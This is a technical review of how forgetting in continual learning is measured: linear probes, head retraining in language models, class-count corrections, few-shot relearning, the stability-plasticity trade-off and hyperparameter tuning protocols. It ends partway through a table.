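A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen features. To probe an old task, researchers freeze the backbone, train a new head on that task's training data, and measure its accuracy on the test data. Davari and colleagues define representation forgetting as the drop in probe accuracy on a task between when the model learns it and a later stage.

They applied this to CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. The table shows accuracy on the first task, in percent.

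| Method | Just after learning | At the end, original head | At the end, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Sequential fine-tuning, network four times as wide | 83.3 | 21.2 | 70.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

With fine-tuning, accuracy dropped by 61.4 points, and a new head (a probe) recovered 44.0 of them. The drop likely occurred because the features changed while the first task's head stayed the same. Recency bias can't explain it, because the test was task-incremental. Replay beat fine-tuning by 40.5 points with the original heads but by only 11.2 with probes. The wider network's advantage was close to zero with the original head but nearly six points with a probe.

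Davari and colleagues conclude that forgetting in the features is much less catastrophic than ordinary accuracy suggests. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that a probe can score well on a task that the backbone has never seen. Features learned from other photographs are often good enough. They therefore divide the loss by what the model gained from the task:

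Relative forgetting = [p(j,j) − p(T,j)] / [p(j,j) − p(j−1,j)],

where p(k,j) is the probe's accuracy on task j after the backbone has trained through task k. Suppose a probe scores 70% before the backbone trains on a task, 86% just after, and 72% at the end. The loss is only 14 points, but the gain was only 16, so the features have lost 88% of what they gained.

Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet. On all but the first few tasks, the features lost nearly everything they had gained, as did the original heads. They then trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after the first network had learned that task, its probe accuracy on it was 12 to 23 points higher than the second network's, depending on which task was left out. By the end of the sequence, the advantage had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points. Almost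 everything the first network seemed to retain about the task could therefore have been learned from the other tasks. This also explains why the earliest tasks seem to be forgotten less, since later tasks keep teaching the general features that the network first learned from them.

The two results are compatible. Davari and colleagues show that the features are still useful for the old task, and Hess and colleagues show that most of this usefulness doesn't come from remembering that task. The lost features are also useful for tasks the model hasn't been trained on. When Hess and colleagues kept a copy of the backbone after every task and probed all the copies together, accuracy on an unseen task was 36.5 points above that of an untrained network, compared with 24.9 for the final backbone alone.

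### Three readings of one language model

Kim and colleagues compared three ways of testing the same model. The first uses the trained head, as in an ordinary benchmark, and the second uses a linear probe. The third uses no trained classifier and measures how well the features separate the classes. For this test, they clustered the test examples by their features, paired clusters with classes to get the best match, and counted the examples that fell in the cluster paired with their class. They repeated this with five clustering algorithms and also tried simpler checks such as the nearest prototype.

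The models included BERT and RoBERTa, which produce features for a classifier, and Pythia, Qwen and Llama, which generate the label as text. The largest had 8 billion parameters, though most experiments used models of about a billion or fewer. The main tests were class-incremental and used five task sequences:

| Sequence | What the model identifies | Classes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic3Datasets | Topic of a text | 25 | 5 |
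| CLINC150 | Purpose of a user's request | 150 | 15 |
| Banking77 | Purpose of a banking query | 77 | 7 |
| FewRel | Relation between two things in a sentence | 80 | 8 |
| TACRED | Relation between two things in a sentence | 40 | 8 |

For sequential fine-tuning of the text-generating models, BWT averaged −86.7 points with the trained head. With a probe, BWT was close to zero for most models and methods, and the clustering scores fell in between. Models with similar BWT under the trained head can also differ widely under another classifier. On Banking77, BWT with the trained head was −86.1 for a Llama model trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, and −88.7 for a Qwen model trained with a replay method called CLSER. When Kim and colleagues classified by nearest prototype instead, BWT was −3.9 for Llama and −36.4 for Qwen.

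The trained head can also make the features look more stable than they are. When Kim and colleagues gave BERT and RoBERTa the task identity of each sentence, BWT with the trained heads was close to zero, but the clustering scores still showed changes in the features.

### How much can a new head recover?

Kim and colleagues next froze the backbones of three text-generating models and, before testing each task, retrained only the head on that task's training data for up to three passes. They restored the old head after each test. They did this for sequential fine-tuning and for three methods that combine distillation with replay of generated text. In one of these, L2KD, a separate model first learns each new task and is then distilled into the main model. The table gives final average accuracy over the three models and five task sequences. Joint training reached 96.38%.

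| Method | Trained head | Retrained head | Recoverable loss | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.07 | 74.73 | 63.65 | 21.65 |
| L2KD | 40.72 | 95.56 | 54.84 | 0.82 |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.63 | 94.14 | 53.50 | 2.25 |
| PCLL | 41.63 | 94.51 | 52.88 | 1.87 |

The last two columns split the gap to joint training:

joint − trained head = (retrained head − trained head) + (joint − retrained head).

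For L2KD, the gap is 55.66 points (96.38 − 40.72), and retraining the head recovers 54.84 of them, or 98.5%. For sequential fine-tuning, the gap is 85.31 points, and a new head recovers about three quarters of it. Kim and colleagues conclude that L2KD needs a better head, while fine-tuning also needs better protection for its backbone.

The averages do not show how much the results differed between datasets. For sequential fine-tuning, the residual loss was about 44 points on FewRel and close to zero on TACRED. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this difference. With its trained head, a Llama model scored 8.4% on FewRel and 12.2% on TACRED, but with retrained heads it scored 51.3% and 98.6%.

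Hess and colleagues' objection to probes applies here too. Kim and colleagues also retrained the head just before and just after the backbone learned each task, so we can estimate how much of the accuracy came from that learning. For Pythia with sequential fine-tuning on TACRED, a retrained head would have scored about 88% before the backbone trained on the task and 99% afterwards, so most of the 99% it reached at the end of the sequence isn't evidence of memory. On FewRel, a retrained head would have scored about 5% before and 83% after, and by the end of the sequence the model had lost 36 of the 78 points it had gained.

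The comparison with joint training also gives the retrained head an advantage. The head is trained on one task just before being tested on that task, so it can learn to favour that task's labels, while the jointly trained model has to choose among the labels of all the tasks. The remaining gap in accuracy may therefore understate the damage to the backbone.

### Facts that disappear and come back

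Language models can retain facts that they can no longer access. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) called this "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They found that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt a model's ability to apply what it knows to an old one. Freezing the model's bottom layers substantially improved performance in four continual learning settings.

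Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a language model can partly recover lost facts without seeing them again. They trained the model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then on new people whose facts overlapped with B's but not with A's. Recall of A soon collapsed, then partly recovered, and later declined slowly and permanently. In the stability gap, old tasks usually recover because replay or a penalty helps to preserve them, but here the model trained only on new facts.

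Palit and colleagues explain this with a small network in which the answers for A come from one half of a vocabulary, and the answers for B and the new facts come from the other. Early training shifts the network's representations of all the facts in the same direction, towards the second half, so the network answers questions about A from the wrong half. But even when accuracy on A was lowest, the network still ranked the right answer first within A's half for most facts in A.

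The recovery depends on a normalisation step that keeps each representation at a fixed size. As the shared shift grows, it leaves less room for the part that is specific to each fact. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them too, so training reverses it. Without normalisation, A never recovered. The slow, lasting loss comes from small changes to the representations of individual facts, which accumulate. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts, which is good evidence that the model still contained them.

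### When the test gets harder

A model that learns nothing can still appear to forget. Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, show this with a classifier that guesses at random in a class-incremental test of five tasks, each with two classes. Its accuracy on every task is 50% after the first stage, then 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% and 10%. Comparing the best earlier score on each old task with the final one gives

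F = (40 + 15 + 6.7 + 2.5)/4 = 16.04 points.

Michel and colleagues call this setup-induced forgetting. To correct for it, they multiply average accuracy after task k by C(k)/C(T), the number of classes so far divided by the final number. The guesser then scores 50% × 2/10 = 10% after the first task, 25% × 4/10 = 10% after the second, and 10% at every later stage. If a real model's corrected accuracy stays flat, its uncorrected accuracy is falling as fast as a guesser's would.

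If all tasks have the same number of classes, they multiply the forgetting measure after task k by

β(k) = (H(T) − 1)(k − 1) / [(H(k) − 1)(T − 1)], where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

After the second task, the guesser's forgetting is 25 points and β is 0.642, which gives a corrected score of 16.04. The corrected score stays the same from then on. So the correction makes scores from different stages easier to compare, but it doesn't remove forgetting caused by the setup from the final score, where β is 1.

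Corrected accuracy did follow a different trend from ordinary accuracy in a single-pass test on Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes in 100 tasks. Ordinary accuracy fell throughout for both GDumb and experience replay, while corrected accuracy rose at first, then levelled off at about task 25 for GDumb and task 65 for replay. However, random guessing is a crude standard, because a perfect classifier's corrected accuracy would rise from 20% to 100% over the five tasks above even though its real accuracy never changed. Hess and colleagues avoid this problem by always having the model choose among the same five classes.

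Counting classes also doesn't measure how similar they are. Suppose a model stores every training image and gives a new image the label of the closest stored one. After it learns beavers, some new otter images will be closer to a stored beaver than to any stored otter, so accuracy on otters falls even though the model has kept every otter image. Melton, Brito da Silva and Wunsch (2026), in *New Metrics for Disambiguating Feature Overlap and Catastrophic Forgetting*, call this class overshadowing. Their Overlap Index measures how much classes overlap in the raw inputs or in the network's features. They use that overlap in a second measure, the Overshadowing and Forgetting Index, to attribute a fall in accuracy to forgetting, overshadowing or both, and it can be calculated while the model is still learning.

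### Relearning from a few examples

People often relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. In *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar and colleagues propose a test for neural networks based on the same idea. They tested each saved model on a task after ten gradient steps on 1, 2, 5 or 10 training examples from that task, and also with no examples. They did this after every stage of training, for past and future tasks, on task sequences built from MNIST and CIFAR-100 images.

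Sequential fine-tuning often scored close to guessing on old tasks when given no examples, but five examples brought it close to the accuracy of methods that had used replay throughout training. Five examples helped much less on tasks the model hadn't yet learned, so it must have retained something from the old ones. The test doesn't show whether the retained knowledge was in the backbone or in the old task's head, because a future task's head is still untrained in the task-incremental sequences.

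The same procedure, applied to future tasks, measures how quickly a model learns. All the methods had similar accuracy on each task just after full training. But with only ten examples to learn from, EWC did worse as the 20-task sequences went on, while fine-tuning and replay improved slightly on the CIFAR-100 version.

Inamdar and colleagues also introduce a score for how fast a model relearns. They plot error against the number of examples, rescale the curve so that its highest error is 1 and its lowest is 0, and take the average height. A lower score is better. Suppose two models both start with an error of 0.80 and reach 0.20 after two examples. If the first has an error of 0.30 after one example and the second has 0.70, they score 0.33 and 0.67. But the rescaling removes the size of the improvement, so a model whose error falls from 0.80 to 0.79 after one example and then stays there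 scores 0.25, which is better than either.

### What matters to someone using the model?

People who use a model get the answers its trained head gives. On Banking77, Kim and colleagues' sequentially fine-tuned Llama model classified only 11.6% of queries correctly. A retrained head would have reached 79.5%, but that doesn't help a customer whose query goes to the wrong department. Retraining the head for each task also requires knowing which task comes next and having its training data, and anyone with all that data could use it for replay or joint training. Kim and colleagues accept this and present the retrained-head results as a diagnosis, not as the accuracy of a usable system.

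The measures therefore answer different questions:

| Measure | Question it answers | Old data it needs, besides test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the trained head | How well does the model work as it is? | None |
| Linear probe | Can a new linear classifier still do the old task with these features? | The task's training data |
| Comparison with a network that skipped the task | How much of that ability came from the old task? | The same data, plus a second training run |
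| Clustering | Do the features still separate the classes? | None |
| Retrained head | How much accuracy would repairing the head recover? | The task's training data, or a small buffer |
| Few-shot relearning | How quickly can the model regain the task? | A few examples |
| Accuracy corrected for the number of classes | Is accuracy falling as fast as a guesser's would? | None |

Kim and colleagues also tested a version of head retraining that a real system could use. It retrains the head once after each task, using a buffer with roughly one example per class from all the tasks so far, and it doesn't require task labels at test time. In four experiments with Llama, it raised average accuracy from 35.9% to 59.7%. This is a large gain for at most 180 stored examples, but accuracy is still well below what joint training usually reaches on these datasets.

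*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) found that even a small replay buffer kept the old classes separable in the features, but correcting the head took a much larger one. The paper's explanation is that when only a few examples of each class are stored, many boundaries separate those examples equally well, and the one that training finds may be wrong for the rest of the class. A model trained with a small buffer can therefore do well on a probe and still give its users poor answers.

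## Do models that remember more learn less?

A stronger penalty on changing the weights usually makes a model forget less and learn less. Chaudhry and colleagues varied the penalty strength λ in class-incremental tests with stored images. In the table, F is average forgetting and I is intransigence, which is how far the model falls short of a jointly trained model on the newest task.

| Method and dataset | λ | ACC (%) | F | I |
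|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 28.9 | 0.38 | −0.17 |
| | 300 | 34.1 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| | 300,000 | 33.7 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Synaptic intelligence, MNIST | 0.1 | 79.3 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| | 100 | 80.3 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| | 10,000 | 78.5 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| RWalk, MNIST | 0.1 | 82.6 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| | 100 | 81.6 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| | 10,000 | 81.6 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Raising EWC's λ from 3 to 300 cut forgetting by 0.10 and raised intransigence by 0.10, yet accuracy rose by five points. These equal changes favour the stronger penalty because forgetting is averaged over nine old tasks, while intransigence here covers only the last task. A further thousandfold increase in λ changed little. RWalk's scores barely changed, which Chaudhry and colleagues attribute to how it rescales each weight's importance.

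Recency bias may explain part of this trade-off, because favouring new classes raises accuracy on the newest task and lowers it on old ones. This bias probably accounts for EWC's intransigence of −0.17 at the weakest setting. The rise to −0.03 may therefore reflect a smaller bias rather than poorer learning of the last ten classes.

### Is the network full?

A network with too few weights for all its tasks has to forget some of what it learned, learn new tasks less well, or both. Chaudhry and colleagues say that forgetting and intransigence (the inability to learn new tasks) usually have a strong negative correlation across models. They read this as a sign that the network's capacity is saturated or that the method uses it badly.

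Small networks reach about 98% accuracy on split MNIST with joint training, so the trade-off there must come from the methods, not from limited capacity. Consistent with this, RWalk forgot about as much as EWC but had lower intransigence when both used the same network and the same number of stored images.

In *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, Kim and Han (2023) found unused capacity on a much larger dataset. They trained networks on 500 ImageNet classes, then added the other 500 in five stages of 100, storing 20 images per old class. After each stage, they froze the network's features and trained a new classifier on them with data from all 1,000 classes.

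For five of the eight methods tested, accuracy stayed almost flat from the first stage to the last, so the features were no better after all 1,000 classes than after the first 500. With fine-tuning and iCaRL, the features got much worse after the first stage. A reference network of the same design, trained at each stage on all the classes so far, improved almost linearly. It also got better at the original 500 classes as others were added, so learning the new classes could have helped with the old ones.

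The remaining method, DER (Dynamically Expandable Representations), did keep improving. At each stage, it adds a new backbone, freezes the old ones and gives the classifier the features from all of them. The added capacity avoids the trade-off, but some of the improvement may come from the classifier having six times as many features by the end. To remove this advantage in their own experiments with saved backbones, Hess and colleagues compressed the combined features back to the original size where appropriate.

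Because the first task is large, stability raises a method's score. Kim and Han found that several successful methods relied on this, although the reference network shows that they didn't need to.

### Does forgetting less help later learning?

If old knowledge is useful for new tasks, a model that keeps more of it should learn them more easily. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that it does in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* They were responding to Hadsell and colleagues (2020) and Wołczyk and colleagues (2021), who had concluded that methods often trade forward transfer for less forgetting.

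Chen and colleagues object that those papers measured transfer by accuracy just after learning, which mixes the usefulness of earlier features with the effect of restrictions that protect old tasks. To separate the two, they train a linear probe after each task, using k examples per class from the next task. The probe's test accuracy, averaged over the sequence, is their forward transfer score. They then discard the probe and continue ordinary training.

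They compared this score with average forgetting on six image benchmarks, using randomly initialized networks on all six and ImageNet-pretrained networks on five. The networks were always given the task each image came from. All 33 rank correlations between less forgetting and better transfer were positive, ranging from 0.16 to 0.92. They were highest on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks (0.86 to 0.92) and lowest on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks of 20 classes, where some were too small to rule out chance.

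This table shows ordinary accuracy and forgetting on the 20-task version of CIFAR-100 for models trained from random weights. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on old tasks, in percentage points, over all stages after the first.

| Method | Old images used | Forgetting | Accuracy just after learning (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | None | 25.8 | 81.3 | 57.5 |
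| A-GEM, a cheaper version of GEM | 20 per class | 18.7 | 81.4 | 64.0 |
| Experience replay | 20 per class | 9.4 | 81.0 | 72.9 |
| Multitask training | All | 9.4 | 82.2 | 73.9 |
| FOMAML | All | 3.1 | 82.4 | 79.8 |

Forgetting varied by almost 23 points, but accuracy just after learning varied by only 1.4. FOMAML forgot the least and was also slightly the best at learning new tasks, so remembering more does not always mean learning less.

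Whether forgetting less caused the better transfer is less clear. Multitask training and FOMAML go back over all the earlier data, which could improve the features directly. Hess and colleagues demonstrated such an effect with a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, then small digits from large ones in noisy images. They tested how well its features could tell odd from even in noisy images. Saved copies of the network from both stages, which together had forgotten nothing, did worse than a network trained on both tasks at once. FOMAML has a further advantage because it trains the model to learn quickly from a few batches, which is close to what the transfer score measures.

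Methods that use no old data are therefore better evidence. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, Chen and colleagues found that EWC reduced average forgetting from 32.1 points to 22.0. Transfer, measured with ten examples per class, rose from 71.6% to 74.3%, though the margins of error overlap. A simpler penalty that constrained all weights equally gave intermediate results on both measures.

Another method that used no old data trained each new head before updating the backbone, and used a smaller step size. Starting from a pretrained network, it had better transfer than FOMAML and multitask training, even where it forgot more of the task sequence. Chen and colleagues attribute this exception to the network having kept more of its ImageNet accuracy. That is plausible, but it means forgetting on the benchmark's own tasks doesn't always predict transfer.

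The benefit was larger on CLEAR, where the same classes return in photographs from later years, than on datasets split into unrelated classes. Chen and colleagues accept that keeping old knowledge could hurt if tasks conflicted, though they consider this rare. Their score leaves out restrictions such as EWC's penalty, so a good score doesn't guarantee the model will learn the next task well.

### A correlation built into the scores

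Kim and colleagues looked for the trade-off in language models by comparing BWT with how much a model gains from training on each task:

Training gain = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ [a(j,j) − a(j−1,j)], with j running from 2 to T.

Their "forward transfer" score measures how much a model improves by learning a task, not how much earlier tasks helped. For each of ten models, they correlated the two scores across combinations of dataset and training method. A negative correlation means that combinations with larger gains also had more forgetting. They repeated this analysis for the trained head, a new linear probe, and clusters of the features.

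| Source of the scores | Mean, ten models | BERT and RoBERTa (four models) | Text-generating models (six) | BERT and RoBERTa, task given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | −0.13 | 0.14 to 0.43 | −0.52 to −0.36 | −0.63 to −0.46 |
| Linear probe | −0.19 | 0.11 to 0.65 | −0.62 to −0.42 | −0.62 to −0.47 |
| Clusters of features | −0.74 | All negative | −0.93 to −0.70 | −0.91 to −0.78 |

The first four columns are for class-incremental tests. The mean correlations for the head and the probe are near zero because the correlations are positive for every BERT and RoBERTa model and negative for every text-generating model. For the clusters, Kim and colleagues tried five clustering algorithms and three scoring methods on each model, and the correlation was negative in all 150 configurations.

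But both scores contain the accuracy just after learning, with opposite signs. For one task, let p be the accuracy before training on it, l the accuracy just after, and f the accuracy at the end. The training gain is l − p and backward transfer is f − l. If l is five points too high by chance, the gain rises by five points and BWT falls by five, although the model's memory is no worse. Suppose p, l and f are independent and each has variance σ². Then

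Cov(l − p, f − l) = −Var(l) = −σ²

Var(l − p) = Var(f − l) = 2σ²

r = −σ² / 2σ² = −0.5.

So three unrelated accuracies would produce what looks like a fairly strong trade-off. An easy dataset that raises all three equally doesn't change this, because the increase cancels in the subtractions. Averaging over tasks weakens the correlation slightly, since BWT leaves out the last task and the gain leaves out the first. With T tasks whose scores are independent of each other, the correlation is −(T−2)/(2(T−1)), or −0.38 for five tasks and −0.46 for 15.

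Statisticians call this mathematical coupling. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, traces the problem to Karl Pearson, who showed in 1897 that dividing two unrelated measurements by the same third one gives ratios with a correlation of about 0.5. One of Tu's examples shows why zero is the wrong point of comparison. In 47 patches of gum disease, coupling alone would have given a correlation of about 0.63 between pocket depth before surgery and percentage improvement. The observed correlation was 0.35, which suggests that deeper pockets healed less well, although compared with zero it seemed to show the opposite.

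How much does −0.74 add, then? It is stronger than −0.5, but a real trade-off isn't the only possible reason. If l varies more than p and f, coupling produces a stronger correlation. When l has s times the standard deviation of the other two, the formula becomes

r = −s² / (s² + 1),

which gives −0.74 when s is about 1.7. *Recovery after stroke* derives a similar result for patients' scores before and after recovery, where the correlation between the starting score and the change approaches −1 as the starting scores become much more variable than the later ones. The 150 configurations don't settle the matter either, because they come from only ten models and all of them share the same coupling.

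Kim and colleagues acknowledge the shared term and say that the sign of the correlation alone is uninformative, so they rely on the contrast between the features and the other two sources of scores. Coupling needn't be equally strong in all three, which weakens this argument. Before training on a new task, the trained head gets almost none of that task's classes right, so p barely varies. If p is fixed, and f and l are independent and equally variable, coupling alone gives a correlation of −0.71.

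The positive correlations for BERT and RoBERTa are striking compared with that figure. With p fixed, a positive correlation means that each extra point of accuracy just after learning went with more than one extra point at the end, which is the opposite of a trade-off. Some of this may only reflect differences between datasets, since a dataset that is easy to learn may also be easy to remember.

BWT can also penalise a model for having had more to lose. On CLINC150, when Kim and colleagues classified by nearest prototype, a Qwen model trained with the replay method CLSER gained 47.8 points per task and later lost 36.4. With plain fine-tuning it gained 5.3 and lost 2.9. CLSER forgot far more, but it still ended about 11 points above where it had started, compared with about two for fine-tuning. (These differences are approximate because the two averages cover slightly different tasks.)

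### Smaller updates and larger models

LoRA trains only small added matrices, so it might forget less and learn less than full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues report this pattern for a Llama model on Banking77. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured once with clusters and once with prototypes.

| Training method | Clusters: BWT | Clusters: gain | Prototypes: BWT | Prototypes: gain |
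|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −3.7 | 6.1 | −2.3 | 6.7 |
| LoRA | −1.9 | 2.7 | −3.9 | 6.3 |
| CLSER | −1.0 | 16.9 | −9.4 | 19.2 |

LoRA lost about half as much as full fine-tuning when measured by clusters, and gained less than half as much. Kim and colleagues conclude that LoRA trades plasticity for stability. This trade-off isn't visible in the trained head's results, where BWT was below −82 for all three methods. But when measured by prototypes, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning and gained about the same. The trade-off isn't general even when measured by clusters, since CLSER had both the largest gain and the smallest loss. On CLINC150, LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning by either measure.

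The effect of model size is clearer. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on each task in turn. In every family, the largest model showed less forgetting in its features than the smallest, while the training gain changed little with size. The sum of BWT and the gain also rose with size. Coupling can't explain this increase, because l appears in both measures and cancels when they are added for each task, (f − l) + (l − p) = f − p.

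Larger models therefore remembered more without learning noticeably less, which fits a trade-off caused by limited capacity better than one that holds for every model. But all these models were pretrained, and the larger ones may separate a new task's classes better before they train on it. They would then have less to gain from training, so similar gains across model sizes don't show that the models are equally able to learn.

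## Do reported gains survive fair tuning?

Researchers usually choose a continual learning method's hyperparameters by training a model through the whole task sequence once for each combination they try. They keep the combination with the best accuracy on validation data from all the tasks, then report its test accuracy on the same sequence. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) described this as the protocol of most work in the field, borrowed directly from ordinary supervised learning.

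Some researchers choose hyperparameters by accuracy on the test data. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, attribute this practice to many papers, including those that introduced BiC, WA, PODNet, DER and FOSTER. They then compare these five methods.

A real continual learner can't use either procedure, because it goes through the sequence only once. It has to choose settings before task 1 without knowing how they will work on task 10. One could train a separate copy of the model for each setting and keep the best copy at the end, but Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* that this takes a lot of extra memory and validation data from every old task. Van de Ven and Tolias acknowledged in 2019 that this kind of grid search breaks the rules of continual learning, although they used one themselves. *Class-incremental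 learning* adds that the search tunes settings for the end of one sequence, so the best settings for ten tasks may be poor for five or twenty.

### How much the search itself can add

Suppose a researcher tries 30 settings that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the measured scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each score has a 97.7% chance of falling below 62%, so the chance that all 30 do is 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. The best score therefore has about an even chance of exceeding 62%, and its average is almost exactly 62%. Reporting that score makes the method look about two points better than it is.

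The bonus grows with the number of settings tried, averaging about 1.5 points for the best of 10 and 2.5 for the best of 90. A method with more hyperparameters to tune can therefore appear a point better than an equally good method with fewer. Averaging each setting over five class orders would reduce the standard deviation to 0.45 and the bonus for 30 settings to 0.9 points. Real settings also differ in quality. If one is far better than the others, it will usually be selected despite the noise, and its score will be about right.

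Running the chosen setting again and scoring it on separate test images removes this bonus. But the setting may also suit these classes and this number of tasks better than others. Measuring that requires testing the setting on a new sequence of tasks.

### Choosing settings without seeing the future

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues proposed reserving the first few tasks in a sequence for tuning. They compared settings on the first three of 20 tasks, going over them as often as necessary, then reset the network and trained it in a single pass through the other 17. Only those 17 counted towards the score. This protocol assumes that later tasks resemble the first three. Three tasks also leave little opportunity for forgetting, so the search may favour settings that protect old tasks too weakly. Mai and colleagues adopted this protocol for their single-pass experiments and warned that results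 from the usual protocol may be too good to reproduce in practice.

In reinforcement learning, settings chosen early in a run can fail badly later. *Position* (2024), a paper on how researchers tune agents meant to learn indefinitely, reports tests of two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC, with settings chosen on the first 1% of a run. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk for the first half and run for the second. SAC at first learned more quickly with these settings than with its defaults, but it learned almost nothing after the switch to running.

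Before his work on the stability gap, De Lange had proposed a method that chooses new settings for each task. *A continual learning survey* (2019) describes two phases:

1. Train a copy of the model on the new task with plain fine-tuning, trying several step sizes. Keep the step size with the highest validation accuracy on that task, and call this accuracy A*.
2. Train the real model with the continual learning method, starting with very strong protection for old tasks. If its accuracy on the new task is below (1 − p)A*, multiply the protection by α and try again.

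The survey allows a method's accuracy on the new task to fall below fine-tuning's by a fraction p = 0.2, and multiplies the method's hyperparameter by α = 0.5 each time it misses that threshold. If fine-tuning reaches 80%, the method has to reach 64%. Suppose EWC gets 50% with λ = 800, 60% with λ = 400 and 66% with λ = 200. The search stops at 200, and the next task starts from there. The search uses no data from earlier or later tasks.

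The choice of p still determines how much plasticity the model gives up. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) uses the same framework with a 95% threshold, so the model in this example would have to reach 76%. That would require a smaller λ and probably cause more forgetting. The framework also works only when researchers know whether raising or lowering each hyperparameter increases plasticity.

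A third approach is to learn the settings as training proceeds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online Hyperparameter Optimization for Class-Incremental Learning*, observe that one set of hyperparameters can't suit every sequence, because a sequence with a large first task requires more stability than one with tasks of equal size.

They define 50 combinations of step size, distillation strengths and type of classifier. At each stage, they set aside a balanced sample of new images and stored old ones, train a temporary copy of the model with one combination, and measure its accuracy on the sample. They do this 25 times, using an algorithm called Exp3 to decide what to try. Exp3 is a bandit algorithm, which means that it learns only the result of the option it tries. After trying combination a and getting reward R, it updates that combination's weight:

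w(a) ← w(a) · exp(ξR / p(a)),

where p(a) was the probability of choosing a, and ξ controls the size of the update. Dividing by p(a) compensates for rarely trying some combinations.

Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with LUCIR, a distillation method. With 25 equal stages, average incremental accuracy was 49.2% with LUCIR's usual settings, 51.6% with fixed settings chosen using all past and future data, and 52.4% with the bandit, which can change settings between stages. When half the classes came first, the scores were 57.5%, 57.5% and 59.3%. The bandit therefore beat the fixed settings in both tests, even though those were chosen with access to future data. However, it requires extra training at every stage and adds hyperparameters such as ξ and the number of trials.

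### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Cha and Cho argue that these remedies never replaced the usual protocol, partly because researchers had applied them to only a few older methods. They propose tuning a method on one dataset, then testing it unchanged on another with the same number of tasks and classes per task. They later named this the Generalizable Two-phase Evaluation Protocol (GTEP).

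For each method, they drew 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and trained each on five class orders, for 150 runs per tuning sequence. They kept the combination with the highest harmonic mean of final accuracy and average incremental accuracy, then trained with it on five class orders of the new dataset. In total, they ran more than 8,000 experiments, all class-incremental.

Their largest test without a pretrained model used two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes, each divided into ten equal tasks. Every method could store 2,000 images. BiC corrects the scores of new classes with two numbers, and DER adds a backbone for each task. FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO are newer methods that also expand the network, with published results slightly better than DER's. The table gives accuracy in percent.

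| Method | Tuning classes: final | Tuning classes: average over stages | New classes: final | New classes: average over stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 44.78 | 59.85 | 44.27 | 61.49 |
| iCaRL (2016) | 42.58 | 61.27 | 42.44 | 63.39 |
| BiC (2019) | 54.22 | 67.31 | 58.77 | 71.81 |
| WA (2020) | 54.67 | 69.54 | 59.89 | 72.93 |
| PODNet (2020) | 55.35 | 68.74 | 57.48 | 71.76 |
| DER (2021) | 63.31 | 72.93 | 70.23 | 77.12 |
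| FOSTER (2022) | 58.36 | 71.99 | 61.46 | 68.41 |
| MEMO (2022) | 57.91 | 71.25 | 61.94 | 71.35 |

BEEF is missing because its training loss became undefined for some class orders in seven of the ten tests. In one of the other three, BEEF's final accuracy was 75.1%, close to DER's 75.8%.

Cha and Cho conclude that the newest methods do much worse on new classes than WA, BiC and PODNet. The average over stages supports this for FOSTER, which is 4.5 points below WA. MEMO is only 1.6 points below WA, which is within the variation between class orders. Both FOSTER and MEMO are still ahead of all three older methods in final accuracy. FOSTER's final accuracy was higher than theirs in all ten tests, but MEMO's fell below PODNet's in four of the five tests where half the classes came in the first task, by up to 13 points.

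DER had the highest final accuracy in nine of the ten tests, and FOSTER beat it in the other. If the newer methods had really improved on DER, they should have beaten it more often. However, DER achieves this accuracy with a network that grows with every task.

It's less clear that tuning caused the reversal. DER's lead over FOSTER in average accuracy grew from 0.9 points on the tuning classes to 8.7 on the new ones, as one would expect if FOSTER's settings fitted the tuning classes too closely. But in final accuracy, DER was already five points ahead on the tuning classes. It was also slightly ahead with the published settings, before any search. Liu and colleagues report FOSTER ahead of DER in six of eight tests, using average accuracy over stages. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in code or data.

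Keeping the test classes the same and changing only the tuning data measures the effect of tuning more cleanly. Cha and Cho's results allow this comparison for 50 CIFAR-100 classes, with 25 in the first task and five in each of the next five tasks. They tuned each method once on the other 50 CIFAR-100 classes and once on 50 ImageNet classes. The table shows final accuracy.

| Method | Tuned on CIFAR-100 | Tuned on ImageNet | Difference |
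|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 48.00 | 42.28 | −5.72 |
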